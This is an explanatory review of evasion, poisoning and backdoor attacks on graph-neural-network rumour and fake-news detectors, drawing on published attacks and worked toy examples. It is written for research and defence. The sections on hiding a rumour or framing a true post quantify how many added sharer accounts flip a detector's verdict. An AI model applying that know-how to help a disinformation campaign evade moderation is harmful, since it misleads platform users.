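# Evasion and poisoning attacks on graph-based rumour detectors

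## How a rumour detector reads a post's spread as a graph

A rumour detector is a machine-learning model that labels a social media post or news item as rumour or non-rumour. The simplest detectors use only the text. Many newer ones also use data on how the post spreads: which accounts share it, what those accounts have shared before, and what people reply. They store this data as a graph, in which nodes represent accounts, posts or articles, and edges represent the shares and replies that connect them. They process the graph with a graph neural network (GNN), a model that computes each node's representation from its own features and those of its neighbours.

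Anyone who controls accounts can add to the graph by sharing and replying. Researchers have therefore studied what happens when someone does this to mislead a trained detector (evasion) or to corrupt a detector's training data (poisoning). Both attacks depend on how the detector builds its graph and what it computes from it.

### Rumour, false rumour and fake news

*Detection and Resolution of Rumours in Social Media* (Zubiaga, Aker et al., 2017) defines a rumour as a circulating item of information whose truth is unverified at the time of posting. It may later prove true, prove false or stay unresolved. *All-in-one* (Kochkina, Liakata and Zubiaga, 2018) uses "non-rumours" to mean all other circulating information.

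Zubiaga and colleagues complained about papers that equate rumour with falsehood, and some still do. *Detection of Rumors and Their Sources in Social Networks* (Sattarov and Choi, 2025) defines a rumour as unverified information, but a few paragraphs later it sets the detector the task of separating rumours from "true information".

Fake news is usually defined more narrowly than rumour. *FakeNewsNet* (Shu, Mahudeswaran and colleagues, 2018) defines it as false information spread deliberately to deceive, but its labels are not based on intent. Fact-checking websites supplied the labels for the fake stories and the real political ones by ruling on whether each story was true. The real celebrity stories, which make up most of the collection, were labelled real only because a trusted entertainment outlet published them. In practice, fake news detectors and detectors of false rumours do much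 the same job, telling false stories from true ones, so "rumour detector" can serve as the name for both.

### Why detectors look beyond the text

Shu and colleagues argue that fake news is written to mislead, so its wording may give little away, but readers' comments can add evidence, as when a credible user says a story is fake. The pattern of sharing may help too. In *Detect Rumors in Microblog Posts Using Propagation Structure via Kernel Learning*, Ma, Gao and Wong (2017) compare two example posts. The rumour starts with an obscure account and takes off when popular accounts join in, while the non-rumour starts with a popular account and ordinary users pass it on directly. Wei, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Propagation Uncertainty*, cite broader evidence from Soroush Vosoughi's work on Twitter, which found that false stories travelled farther, faster and deeper than true ones.

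In *DECOR*, Wu and Hooi (2023) found that using a graph improved accuracy on two sets of news articles, Politifact and Gossipcop. They trained models on the older 80% of each set and tested them on the newest 20%. The best text-only model, a fine-tuned version of the language model BERT, reached 85.9% on Politifact and 85.0% on Gossipcop. A standard GNN that also used the articles' shared readership reached 89.7% and 91.5%. The Gossipcop result is stronger evidence, because the Politifact test set has only about 100 articles and the gap there is roughly four articles.

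The shape of the spread accounts for only part of such gains, and knowing who shared a story seems to help more than knowing how it passed between them. In *User Preference-aware Fake News Detection*, Dou, Shu and colleagues (2021) deleted every edge from their graphs but kept the information about who had shared each story. Accuracy fell from 85.6% to 81.6% on Politifact and from 95.5% to 93.9% on Gossipcop. Their text-only baselines reached at most 76.5% and 85.8%.

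### Four ways to draw the graph

The same shares and replies can yield quite different graphs, as Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2024) show by comparing several designs in *A General Black-box Adversarial Attack on Graph-based Fake News Detectors*.

The oldest design in this literature is the propagation tree, with the source post at its root and the replies and reposts as its descendants. Ma and colleagues give each node the poster's profile, the post's text and the delay since the source post. Dou and colleagues instead use the accounts that shared the story as the nodes below the root. Each story has its own tree, so the model normally classifies a whole graph, although a designer can also have it classify the root node.

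The edges of such a tree are partly guesswork. To reconstruct who passed a story to whom on Twitter, Dou and colleagues assume that each account got it from the most recent earlier sharer it follows. If the account follows none of the earlier sharers, they assume it got the story from the one with the most followers.

A user-post graph puts all accounts and posts into a single network, whose only edges join accounts to the posts they shared. Wang, Dou and colleagues (2023) use this kind of graph in *Attacking Fake News Detectors via Manipulating News Social Engagement*, and their model classifies each post node. Two posts shared by the same account are two edges apart, so an account's whole sharing record can affect how the model classifies each post it shared.

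*Interpretable and Effective Reinforcement Learning for Attacking against Graph-based Rumor Detection* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) uses a mixed graph of users, messages and comments. Its edges represent posting or reposting a message, commenting on a message, and links between users, which arise when one user reposts the other's message or both repost the same one. The detector gives each message node a probability and ranks the messages by suspicion, and the platform removes the highest-ranked ones. Some detectors split a mixed graph into parts. PSIN, described in the survey *Fake News Detection Through Graph-based Neural Networks* (2023), divides it into a propagation tree, a follower graph and a user-post graph, runs a separate network on each and combines the results.

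Wu and Hooi's news engagement graph has only articles as nodes, and the model classifies these nodes. The weight of the edge between two articles reflects how many active users, meaning those with at least three shares, shared both. If E is the matrix of how often each user (row) shared each article (column), the weights are the entries of EᵀE. For example, two users who each shared both articles once give that pair a weight of 2.

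| Graph | Nodes | Edges | What the model classifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propagation tree | One source post with its replies and reposts, or its sharers | Reply or repost, sometimes estimated | Usually the whole graph |
| User-post graph | Accounts and posts | Account shared post | Each post node |
| Mixed graph | Users, messages, comments | Posting, commenting, user-to-user ties | Each message node |
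| News engagement graph | Articles | Readers in common | Each article node |

### From neighbours to a verdict

A GNN starts with a list of numbers, a vector, for each node. For a post this usually encodes its words; for an account it may encode the words of its past posts. The network then updates every vector in rounds, which the literature calls layers. Wang and colleagues give the general form of one update:

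$$h_v^{(l)} = \sigma\Big(h_v^{(l-1)} \oplus \mathrm{AGG}^{(l)}\big(\{h_u^{(l-1)} : (u,v)\in E\}\big)\Big)$$

Here h_v is the vector of node v, l is the layer number, and E is the set of edges. AGG condenses the neighbours' vectors into one by taking their sum, mean or weighted mean. ⊕ combines the result with the node's own vector, either by adding the two or by placing them end to end. σ is a simple non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Training sets the weights inside these operations so that the final labels are correct as often as possible. In a user-post graph, a post's vector reflects its sharers after one layer, and also the other posts they shared after two.

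To label a node, a small classifier takes that node's final vector and returns a probability. To label a whole tree, the model first combines all the final node vectors into one, usually by taking their mean. This step is called the readout. The Politifact trees of Dou and colleagues have 131 nodes on average. In a tree of that size, each node directly contributes less than 1% of the mean, though it also affects its neighbours' vectors.

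In a toy detector, every post and every account has a suspicion value between 0 and 1. A post's score is half its own suspicion plus half the mean suspicion of its sharers, and the detector flags any post that scores above 0.6. A post at 0.8 with three sharers at 0.9 scores 0.4 + 0.45 = 0.85, so the detector flags it. It also flags a blandly worded post at 0.4 with the same sharers, which scores 0.65, although the text alone would have passed. An alarming but accurate report at 0.8 whose sharers are all at 0.2 scores 0.5 and passes. Because the mean includes every account that has shared the post, adding sharers, which are the post's neighbours in the graph, can change the verdict.

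This is a GNN with a single layer, one number per node and fixed weights. Real detectors use a vector of several hundred numbers per node and learn their weights from data, but they also assume that a node's neighbours are informative about it.

That assumption relies on homophily, the tendency of linked nodes to have similar features, such as replies on the same subject as the post. In the news engagement graph, the similarity that matters is truthfulness. Wu and Hooi found that two fake articles tend to have more readers in common than their overall readership would predict, while a real and a fake article tend to have fewer. Similarity of topic may be a poor guide there. When they tried two general methods for cleaning up graphs, accuracy on Politifact dropped to 77.5% and 74.4%, below every text-only model. They tentatively suggest that such methods weaken links between articles with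 dissimilar text, although two fake stories on different subjects can share readers.

### The models that attacks target

Researchers who attack rumour detectors keep returning to a handful of models. Three of them are general-purpose GNNs that differ mainly in how they aggregate:

- The graph convolutional network (GCN) adds up the vectors of a node and its neighbours with weights that depend only on how many links each has.
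- GraphSAGE condenses the neighbours separately, often by a plain mean, and then joins the result to the node's own vector.
- The graph attention network (GAT) learns how much weight each neighbour deserves, from the features of the two nodes.

The other detectors were designed specifically for detecting rumours. *Rumor Detection on Social Media with Bi-Directional Graph Convolutional Networks* (Bian, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) introduces BiGCN, which runs two graph convolutional networks (GCNs) over each propagation tree. One passes information down from the root to follow chains of sharing, and the other passes it up to capture how widely each post fans out. Both attach the source post's features to every node at each layer. BiGCN then averages the node features and feeds the result to a classifier. It correctly labelled 88.6% of Twitter15 posts and 88.0% of Twitter16 posts, compared with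 72.3% and 73.7% for an earlier neural network that also worked on trees.

Wei and colleagues kept this two-way design in EBGCN but stopped treating every edge as reliable. They reasoned that rumour producers create fake supporting posts or remove opposing ones, and that collected trees are incomplete. EBGCN recomputes each edge's strength from the difference between the vectors of the two posts it connects, so that doubtful edges can have less influence.

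UPFD, the model of Dou and colleagues, represents each sharer by that account's 200 most recent tweets, on the theory that people share what fits their existing beliefs. Its best version encodes the tweets with BERT, passes the results through GraphSAGE, and joins the resulting graph vector to a vector for the story's text. For suspended or deleted accounts, Dou and colleagues used tweets from other sharers of the same story.

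DECOR is an addition to a GNN on the news engagement graph. Two very popular articles will have many readers in common whether or not they are alike, so a heavy edge between them is weak evidence of similarity. Wu and Hooi borrow a statistical model in which the expected overlap grows with the product of the two articles' degrees (the total weight of their edges). Overlap beyond that expectation is evidence that the articles are either both real or both fake. A small neural network learns a flexible version of this rule and scales each edge accordingly. With DECOR, the accuracy of the plain GCN rose from 89.7% to 94.8% on Politifact and from 91.5% to 93.1% on Gossipcop.

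### The datasets

Nearly all of this work relies on six datasets released between 2016 and 2018, so its results are limited evidence about present-day platforms.

| Dataset | Published | Size | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weibo | 2016 | 4,664 events | 2,313 false rumours, 2,351 true |
| Twitter15 | 2017 | 1,490 trees | 374 non-rumours; 370 false, 372 true, 374 unverified rumours |
| Twitter16 | 2017 | 818 trees | 205 non-rumours; 205 false, 205 true, 203 unverified rumours |
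| PHEME | 2016, extended 2018 | 6,425 threads | 4,023 non-rumours; 638 false, 1,067 true, 697 unverified rumours |
| Politifact | 2018 | 1,056 articles | 432 fake, 624 real |
| Gossipcop | 2018 | 22,140 articles | 5,323 fake, 16,817 real |

The moderation centre of Weibo, a Chinese platform, supplied the labels for the Weibo collection. The other five collections draw their posts from Twitter. Ma and colleagues labelled the Twitter15 and Twitter16 trees using rumour-debunking sites. A post that denies a false rumour is labelled "true" in these collections, so the label describes the post's position and not the underlying claim. PHEME covers nine news events, including the Charlie Hebdo shooting and the Germanwings crash, and journalists judged which rumours were true. This judgement takes expertise, and when a member of Kochkina's team without journalistic training tried it, their labels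 matched the journalists' on only 60–65% of the rumour stories from the five largest events.

FakeNewsNet consists of two datasets, Politifact for political news and Gossipcop for celebrity news, each named after the fact-checking site it draws on. The Gossipcop site mostly covered dubious stories, so Shu and colleagues took the dataset's real articles from the entertainment outlet E! Online and treated everything it published as true. A model could therefore score well on the Gossipcop dataset partly by learning to recognise one publisher.

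Papers can use different versions of a dataset under the same name. Dou and colleagues used 314 Politifact and 5,464 Gossipcop stories, half of them fake in each case, while Wu and Hooi used 497 and 16,599. A model that labelled every article real would be right 50% of the time on the first version of Gossipcop and 76% on the second, so accuracies from the two papers are not comparable. For Twitter15 and Twitter16, *Estimating predictive uncertainty for rumour verification models* (2020) lists 1,374 and 735 trees, which contain about an eighth and a tenth of the original posts respectively. Many of the Twitter accounts in FakeNewsNet are no longer accessible, so *Nothing Stands Alone* (2022) reuses Dou and colleagues' copy instead of collecting the data again.

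The classification task can also differ between papers. Wei and colleagues used only PHEME's 2,402 rumours and sorted them into true, false and unverified. In *LLM-Enhanced Rumor Detection via Virtual Node Induced Edge Prediction*, Tao, Wang and Jiang (2026) used PHEME's five largest events and separated rumours from non-rumours. They also call Weibo's 2,351 true items non-rumours, while Bian and colleagues call them true rumours.

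### Graphs and language models in 2025 and 2026

Propagation is still one of several kinds of evidence that current detectors use. Sattarov and Choi's survey divides detection methods into those that use content, propagation or the source, and hybrids of these. The newest hybrids use large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots.

Tao and colleagues use a language model to modify the reply tree. For every reply, the model receives the chain of posts from the source down to that reply and estimates the probability that the source post is a rumour. The system adds a "virtual" node that stands for "is a rumour" and links it to the replies whose chains score above a threshold. If too few qualify, it links the highest-scoring fifth. A GNN, in their main example a two-way GAT, then classifies the source post by predicting whether an edge should join it to the virtual node. They use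 the GNN for the final decision because different language models erred in different directions, some over-cautious and some lenient.

*Ahead of the Spread* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents AVOID, a detector for stories that nobody has shared yet and that therefore have no graph to analyse. A text classifier labels the stories on which its confidence is high. For the rest, language-model agents with personas drawn from real users' comments simulate the sharing. Most of them comment, forward, like or only view the story, and a few can check facts and issue warnings. The detector then combines the text with the graph of this simulated spread, which contains no real accounts.

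Some platforms offer little reply structure for a detector to use. In *Beyond the "Truth"*, Casanova and Alvarez (2026) searched nearly 15 million Truth Social posts for election rumours, which they defined strictly as posts that contradict established facts. Deep reply trees with a mix of opinions are uncommon there, and running elaborate language-model procedures on every post would have cost too much. Their detector instead combines a fine-tuned text classifier, a keyword filter and two rounds of checking by a small language model, and it uses no graph.

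## Evasion and poisoning: attacks after and before training

Training sets a rumour detector's parameters, the weights it uses to judge new posts once deployed. An evasion attack changes the graphs of posts given to the deployed detector without changing its parameters. A poisoning attack changes the training data so that training produces different parameters.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) divides attacks at the same point. It is the current edition of NIST AI 100-2, the US standards agency's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Its definition of "poisoning" is broader and includes directly altering the model's parameters or training code. Someone who can only share and reply has no such access, so here "poisoning" means data poisoning.

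### The two formulas

Let D be the training data, meaning graphs with their labels, and let T be the graphs of the posts that the detector will judge later. A hat marks a version that the attacker has changed. The evasion attacker's problem is

$$\max_{\hat T \in \Phi(T)} \mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}\big(f_{\theta^*}(\hat T)\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}\big(f_{\theta}(D)\big)$$

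and the poisoning attacker's problem is

$$\max_{\hat D \in \Phi(D)} \mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}\big(f_{\theta^*}(T)\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}\big(f_{\theta}(\hat D)\big)$$

Both are adapted from Erdogan, Geisler and Günnemann (2023), in *Poisoning × Evasion*, who write them for a single graph that serves as D and T at once. The other symbols are:

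- f_θ is the detector, and θ stands for its parameters.
- L_train measures how far the detector's verdicts on the training data are from the labels. "arg min" selects the parameter values that make this distance smallest, and θ* is the name for those values.
- L_atk is the attacker's score, which rises as the detector makes more of the errors that the attacker wants.
- Φ(T) is the set of all versions of T that the attacker could produce within the budget, the largest number of accounts, edges or messages the attack may use. Φ(D) is the same for the training data.

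Wang and colleagues apply the evasion formula to a user-post graph. L_atk is the number of target posts that the detector misclassifies. Under Φ, the attacker may add at most Δ_e shares from at most Δ_u accounts but may not delete any, since a platform may keep a record of deleted shares. For propagation trees, *SINCon* (2025) describes an attacker who may add up to Δ messages to a rumour's tree, each in reply to one existing message, and who stops once the detector labels the tree a non-rumour.

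In an evasion attack, the detector's parameters θ* have already been learned from clean data, and the attacker cannot change them. The attacker can therefore evaluate a possible change to the input by running the trained detector once. In a poisoning attack, the detector is trained on the changed data D̂, so each possible change leads to a different θ*, and evaluating one exactly takes a full training run. The attacker has to solve a bilevel problem, in which one optimisation problem is nested inside another.

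Testing every combination of edge changes is infeasible even on small graphs. Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, note that a graph with N nodes has N² places to add or delete an edge, so a budget of Δ changes allows "N² choose Δ" combinations. For 1,000 nodes and five changes, that is about 8 × 10²⁷. Their method traces back through every training step to estimate how much each edge affects the trained detector's errors. It then changes the edge with the largest estimated effect and repeats until the budget runs out. The attacker does not know the test nodes' true labels, so one version of the method instead uses labels predicted by the attacker's own model.

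### The toy detector under both attacks

An evasion attacker changes a post's score but not the toy detector's threshold of 0.6. Half of the score comes from the post's own suspicion and half from the mean suspicion of its sharers. The post with a suspicion of 0.8 and three sharers at 0.9 scored 0.85. If the attacker gets six accounts with good records, each at 0.1, to share it too, the mean for the nine sharers falls to about 0.37 and the score to about 0.58, so the post passes.

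If 100 accounts at 0.9 had already shared the post, the same six would leave its score near 0.83. The attacker would need 167 accounts, because offsetting every three original sharers takes five added ones. Evading a detector that averages in this way therefore takes the fewest accounts early in a post's spread.

Poisoning requires a detector that learns from data. Suppose the toy detector sets its threshold midway between the mean scores of the rumours and non-rumours in its training set. If the rumours average 0.8 and eight non-rumours average 0.4, the threshold is 0.6 as before. The attacker then adds two posts that score 0.9 to the training set, labelled "non-rumour". The non-rumour mean rises to (8 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.9) / 10 = 0.5, and the threshold rises to 0.65. The detector now misses a rumour that scores 0.62, even though the attacker never altered that rumour.

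Vassilev and colleagues call the use of false labels "label flipping". They also describe clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker controls training examples but not their labels. They consider this more realistic when labelling happens outside the training process, as it often does for rumours, which fact-checkers or moderators label. Clean-label poisoning also works against the toy detector. Suppose each of the eight non-rumours has a suspicion of 0.4 and three sharers at 0.4. If two accounts at 0.9 also share each post, adding sixteen shares in total, each post's score rises to 0.5 and the threshold again moves to 0.65.

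The two attacks also scale differently. The evasion attacker has to repeat the work for each post, while a poisoning attacker who shifts the threshold once lets through every rumour that scores between 0.6 and 0.65, including other people's. Erdogan and colleagues found a similar pattern on three citation networks, where a GNN sorts scientific papers by topic. They allowed changes to 5% of the edges and varied the number of papers in the test set. Evasion became much harder as the test set grew, while poisoning was less affected. The difference was clearest on the largest network.

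### Evasive replies that become training data

An attacker may add replies to a rumour to get it past the detector, and the platform may later collect that rumour's tree to train a new version. The replies were an evasion attack on the old version, but whether they harm the new one depends largely on how the tree is labelled.

Suppose the toy detector is trained on eight rumours averaging 0.8 and eight non-rumours averaging 0.4, and two more rumours evade it by scoring 0.58 with the help of added sharers. If nobody has debunked them and they enter the training set as non-rumours, the threshold rises from 0.6 to about 0.62, and the evasion has turned into poisoning. If a fact-checker has labelled them correctly, the mean score of the rumours falls and the threshold drops to just under 0.58, low enough to flag both, so the attack has improved the detector. Defenders do this on purpose in adversarial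 training, which adds attacked examples with correct labels to the training data. A platform that uses its detector's own verdicts as labels would poison its training set, because a successful evasion is by definition a rumour that the detector classified as a non-rumour.

A detector that retrains every week is best treated as a series of detectors, each with its own θ*. A reply posted on Wednesday can be evasion against this week's version and poisoning against next week's, so both terms are relative to a particular set of parameters. Wang and colleagues assume that their target was trained on clean data, and Lyu and colleagues attack a detector that is already trained. Their results therefore measure only the immediate effect of the added edges and leave out any effect on later versions.

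There is evidence from other fields that attackers exploit retraining. Vassilev and colleagues list three incidents, all involving systems that kept learning from new input:

- Attackers sent millions of emails to corrupt Gmail's spam filter, so that later malicious emails would get through.
- Someone submitted many near-copies of one ransomware family to a virus-sharing platform, which led the VirusTotal service to misclassify that family.
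- Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay in less than 24 hours in 2016.

Vassilev and colleagues also describe a slower poisoning method against detectors that protect industrial plants. Operators often retrain these detectors on recent sensor readings, because normal readings drift over time. An attacker can imitate the signals of a corrupted sensor while the data is being collected, so that a real attack later looks normal. A rumour detector retrained on recent activity to update its model of normal sharing would have a comparable weakness. Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult to carry out in practice, because the attacker needs some control over training. None of their documented cases involves a rumour detector.

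### Backdoors

A backdoor attack is poisoning that makes the detector err only when a pattern chosen by the attacker, the trigger, is present. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attack on Propagation-based Rumor Detectors*, define it for propagation trees with two conditions:

$$f_{\theta_t}\big(m(G; g_t)\big) = y_t \qquad\qquad f_{\theta_t}(G) = f_{\theta}(G)$$

G is a clean tree, g_t is the trigger, and m is the operation that inserts the trigger into the tree. θ stands for the parameters after clean training and θ_t for those after poisoned training. The condition on the left requires the poisoned detector to give any tree with the trigger the attacker's chosen label, y_t. The condition on the right requires it to give trees without the trigger the same labels as a clean detector would, so that ordinary accuracy tests don't reveal the attack.

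A backdoor attack requires the attacker to act both before training and after deployment. Before training, the attacker inserts a trigger into a small share of the training trees and changes their labels to the target label y_t, so the detector learns to associate the trigger with that label. After deployment, the attacker inserts the trigger into the tree of a rumour they want the detector to miss. *Backdoor Attacks to Graph Neural Networks* (2020) also deals with the classification of whole graphs, and its trigger is a small pattern of connected nodes that stays the same at both stages. *Unnoticeable Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (2023) covers attacks on one large graph, where the attacker attaches triggers to individual nodes.

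*Practicable Black-box Evasion Attacks on Link Prediction in Dynamic Graphs* (2024) classes a backdoor as a special type of poisoning that also changes test graphs. This fits the formulas. Although the attacker acts after deployment, as in evasion, the trigger works only on parameters fitted to altered data, whereas evasion exploits weaknesses that the detector acquired from clean data. The toy detector cannot hold a backdoor because it learns only a threshold, and any shift in the threshold also affects posts without the trigger.

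For the planting step, an attacker must be able to alter the training data. Guan, Du and Liu (2023) note in *XGBD* that some people train on graph datasets from third parties or untrusted websites. Researchers plausibly face this risk because they share a handful of public rumour collections. A platform that collects and labels its own data would be exposed in other ways, such as the retraining described above.

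Erdogan and colleagues describe a "symbiotic" attack that divides one budget between poisoning and evasion, so that the poisoning weakens the model before the evasion attack. It has no trigger, so it is an exception to the later claim by Vassilev and colleagues that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data. Changing 5% of the edges of PubMed, a citation network, cut a GCN's accuracy from 78% to 41% under evasion alone, 12% under poisoning alone and 3% under the combination. Only 20 papers per topic had labels, out of nearly 20,000 in total, and Erdogan and colleagues link the severity of the poisoning to this scarcity. Against a GAT on the smaller network Cora, the combination was weaker than evasion alone, leaving 29% accuracy rather than 22%.

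### Learning and predicting on one graph

The formulas treat D and T as separate, which suits propagation trees because each post has its own tree. On a single large graph, D and T can coincide. In transductive learning, the model trains on the whole graph, including the nodes it will later classify, but without those nodes' labels. In inductive learning, the nodes to be classified join the graph after training.

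Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, observed that the division into evasion and poisoning fits transductive learning badly, because changing the node under attack also changes the training data. They concluded that a realistic test has to retrain the model on the altered graph. The survey *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Graph Data* (2018) accordingly classifies most attacks on graph models as poisoning.

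The measured damage from poisoning depends heavily on whether the setting is transductive or inductive. When Erdogan and colleagues poisoned a GCN on Cora, accuracy fell from 78% to 46% in the transductive setting, but only from 75% to 68% in the inductive one. A likely reason is that in the transductive case, the altered edges still surround the test nodes when the model makes its predictions. Evasion left almost the same accuracy in both settings, 41% and 42%.

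Evasion tests can be misleading when the model has already trained on the test nodes. Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023) show in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* that a model can then achieve perfect robustness trivially, by storing the clean graph from training and using it in place of any altered graph it receives. No attack can change its answers, but the stored graph doesn't help it classify new nodes.

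Gosch and colleagues re-examined an earlier defence based on adversarial training and found that most of its benefit came from also training the model on its own predictions for the clean graph's test nodes. A more flexible GNN trained the same way kept nearly constant accuracy under severe attack, because it had memorised which features went with which predicted label and could ignore the edges. *EvA* (2025) likewise warns of a false sense of robustness, and *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* (2022) argues that an evasion test requires a model trained inductively.

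Rumour detectors that use user-post graphs are the most exposed to the problem of memorising the clean graph. In their formula, Wang and colleagues fit the detector on the full clean graph, then add shares to that same graph and count the errors on the target posts. If the detector had memorised the clean graph, this test would understate the strength of their attack and overstate the strength of any defence tested the same way. New posts arrive constantly on a working platform, so a test that withholds the target posts from training is closer to actual use.

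## Global and targeted attacks: which verdicts the attacker wants to change

A global attack aims to lower a detector's accuracy over all posts. A targeted attack aims to change the detector's verdict on posts the attacker has chosen. Lyu and colleagues call global attacks "untargeted", and the survey *Deep Learning on Graphs* (2018) calls them "non-targeted".

In the formulas for evasion and poisoning, this choice affects only the attacker's score, L_atk. In its simplest form, the score counts errors:

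$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}} = \sum_{v \in S} \mathbb{1}\big[f_{\theta^*}(v) \neq y_v\big]$$

Here f_θ*(v) is the verdict on post v, y_v is its true label, and the term in the sum is 1 when the two differ and 0 otherwise. S contains every post the detector will classify in a global attack, but only the posts the attacker has chosen in a targeted one.

Both global and targeted attacks can use either evasion or poisoning, and researchers have built all four combinations for general GNNs. *GANI* (Fang, Wen and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of each: RL-S2V (targeted evasion), AFGSM (targeted poisoning), TDGIA (global evasion) and NIPA (global poisoning).

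"Global" and "targeted" describe the attacker's aim, regardless of side effects. Someone who poisons the toy detector only to get one rumour past it is making a targeted attack, even though the raised threshold also lets other people's rumours through.

### Four attacks on general graphs

The first of these attacks, Nettack, is targeted. Zügner and colleagues published it in 2018 and tested it mainly on citation networks. For a chosen node, it searches for changes to edges and features that raise the probability of a wrong class relative to the node's original class. At each step it makes the single change that raises this relative probability most on a surrogate model, a simplified GCN that stands in for the target model.

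Zügner and colleagues tested Nettack on a GCN as both an evasion and a poisoning attack, and the GCN misclassified almost every target in both cases. In the poisoning test on the Cora network, the attack could make two more changes than the target had links, and the share of targets classified correctly fell from 90% to 1%. When the attack could manipulate only five of the target's neighbours and not the target itself, the GCN still classified 67% of targets correctly.

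A year later, Zügner and Günnemann observed that all existing attacks on node classification were targeted, and introduced a global poisoning attack, now usually called Metattack, the method that traces each edge's effect back through training. On Cora-ML, a version of the same citation network, changing 5% of the edges (about 400) raised a GCN's error rate from 16.6% to 24.5%. On another citation network, Citeseer, the error rate rose from 28.5% to 34.6%, which was worse than that of a simple classifier that ignored the links. About four-fifths of the changes on Cora-ML were added edges, mostly between nodes of different classes. This matters for rumour detectors because their attackers can usually add links but not delete other people's.

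Zügner and Günnemann also used Nettack as a global attack on Citeseer by aiming it at one randomly chosen node after another. With the same number of changes, the error rate reached 31.9%, so the targeted attacks raised the overall error rate, but by less than an attack designed to be global.

Aim and timing are separate choices, but an attack built for one timing can fail at the other. Zügner and Günnemann let Metattack, a poisoning attack, change 25% of Cora-ML's edges. A model trained on the altered graph classified only about half the nodes correctly, even when tested on the clean graph. Metattack was much weaker as an evasion attack, since a model trained on the clean graph lost very little accuracy when tested on the altered graph.

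Fang and colleagues' GANI, also a global poisoning attack, changes no existing links. They point out that an attacker on a social network can hardly edit other users' relationships but can create new accounts. GANI adds new nodes one by one, in three steps:

1. It gives the new node a number of links copied from a randomly chosen existing node, up to twice the average.
2. It gives the node features that are common in one class, so that it resembles ordinary members of that class.
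3. It selects neighbours with a genetic algorithm, which recombines and mutates candidate sets of links and keeps those that cause the most errors in a surrogate model. Ties go to the set that most reduces the share of neighbours with the same label.

GANI cut a GCN's accuracy on Cora from 83.6% to 77.3% by adding 5% more nodes, about 120. When it used the true labels of all nodes instead of a surrogate model's predictions, accuracy fell further, to 74.9%. A global attacker may therefore lack information that a targeted attacker has, since people who spread a rumour often know that it is one. The evidence is mixed, though, because true labels made Metattack stronger against a GCN on only one of three networks.

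Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Minimum Topology Attacks for Graph Neural Networks*, returned to single targets but dropped the fixed budget, which is too small for some nodes and larger than necessary for others. Their attack, MiBTack, searches for the fewest edge changes that make the model misclassify a given node. It finds the most damaging changes within a trial budget, lowers the budget if they succeed, raises it if they fail, and repeats. The attack requires full access to the model's parameters.

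MiBTack made a GCN misclassify all 250 randomly chosen targets on Cora with 330 edge changes in total, or 1.3 per node. On Polblogs, a much denser network of political blogs, it needed 1,961, nearly eight per node. Nodes with more links generally took more changes. These totals add up separate attacks on single nodes, so they don't measure the effect of making all the changes at once. Zhang and colleagues mainly tested evasion. When they retrained the models on the altered graphs, the attack still worked on nearly all targets, provided it pushed them further past the decision boundary, which took more edge changes.

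### Hiding a rumour or framing a true post

A detector with two labels can make two kinds of error, and an attacker may want only one of them. Someone spreading a rumour wants the detector to label it a non-rumour, while someone who wants to suppress an accurate report would try to get it labelled a rumour.

Published attack objectives differ in which verdicts they aim to change. Zügner and Günnemann call their attack "unspecific" because any wrong class counts as a success. The objective in *SINCon* covers only rumours that the attacker wants labelled as non-rumours. Wang and colleagues count every target post that the detector misclassifies, and Zhu and colleagues aim to alter the prediction for a target news item, so both objectives allow changes in either direction.

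The word "targeted" can be confusing here because, in research on image classifiers, it often means that the attacker chooses which wrong label the model gives. With two labels, only one label is wrong for any post, so choosing the post also determines the wrong label. Twitter15 and Twitter16 have four labels, so a false rumour can be misclassified as true, unverified or a non-rumour. An attacker who wants people to believe the rumour may gain little if it is labelled "unverified", although this would count as a success in a simple tally of errors.

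An attacker also needs accounts with good records to hide a rumour, but accounts with bad records to frame a post. Bad records are probably easier to get, since an account can earn one by sharing known rumours. In the toy detector, the alarming but accurate report had a suspicion of 0.8, and its sharers were all at 0.2. Suppose it had three sharers. If two accounts at 0.9 also share the report, the mean suspicion of its sharers rises to 0.48 and its score rises from 0.5 to 0.64, so the detector flags it. Framing a blandly worded post at 0.4 with the same three sharers would take 19 such accounts.

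Overall accuracy does not show whether an attack hides rumours or gets non-rumours flagged. Suppose a detector correctly labels 90 of 100 rumours and 90 of 100 non-rumours. An attack that hides 40 of the detected rumours lowers accuracy from 90% to 70% and leaves half the rumours undetected. An attack that gets 40 more non-rumours flagged lowers accuracy by the same amount, but leaves half the non-rumours wrongly flagged. Distinguishing the two attacks requires separate error rates for rumours and non-rumours.

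### Cases that test the definitions

A campaign that wants to hide 200 of its own rumours is making a targeted attack, because it gains nothing from errors on other people's posts. The number of targets doesn't change this, even though 200 extra errors would lower accuracy on the Weibo collection by about four percentage points. Lyu and colleagues define their target set as all the rumours among the messages that the attacker controls.

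The tests in *SINCon* apply the attack to every rumour in the test set, but they are better described as a long series of targeted attacks than as a global attack. Each rumour has its own tree and its own budget of 50 messages, and a message added to one tree cannot change the verdict on another. At that budget, hiding 200 rumours could take up to 10,000 messages.

In a graph that connects many posts, attacks on different targets can interfere with each other. Lyu and colleagues describe how a new link between two parts of a graph can make one message less suspicious and another more so, which is a problem for the attacker if both messages belong to the campaign.

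If a platform always removes a fixed number of messages, such as the three ranked most suspicious, an attack that pushes one of them out of that group inevitably moves another in. In an example from Lyu and colleagues, the attacker's rumour A escapes removal, but rumour D, also the attacker's, moves into the top three. A better attack lets both escape by moving someone else's message up instead.

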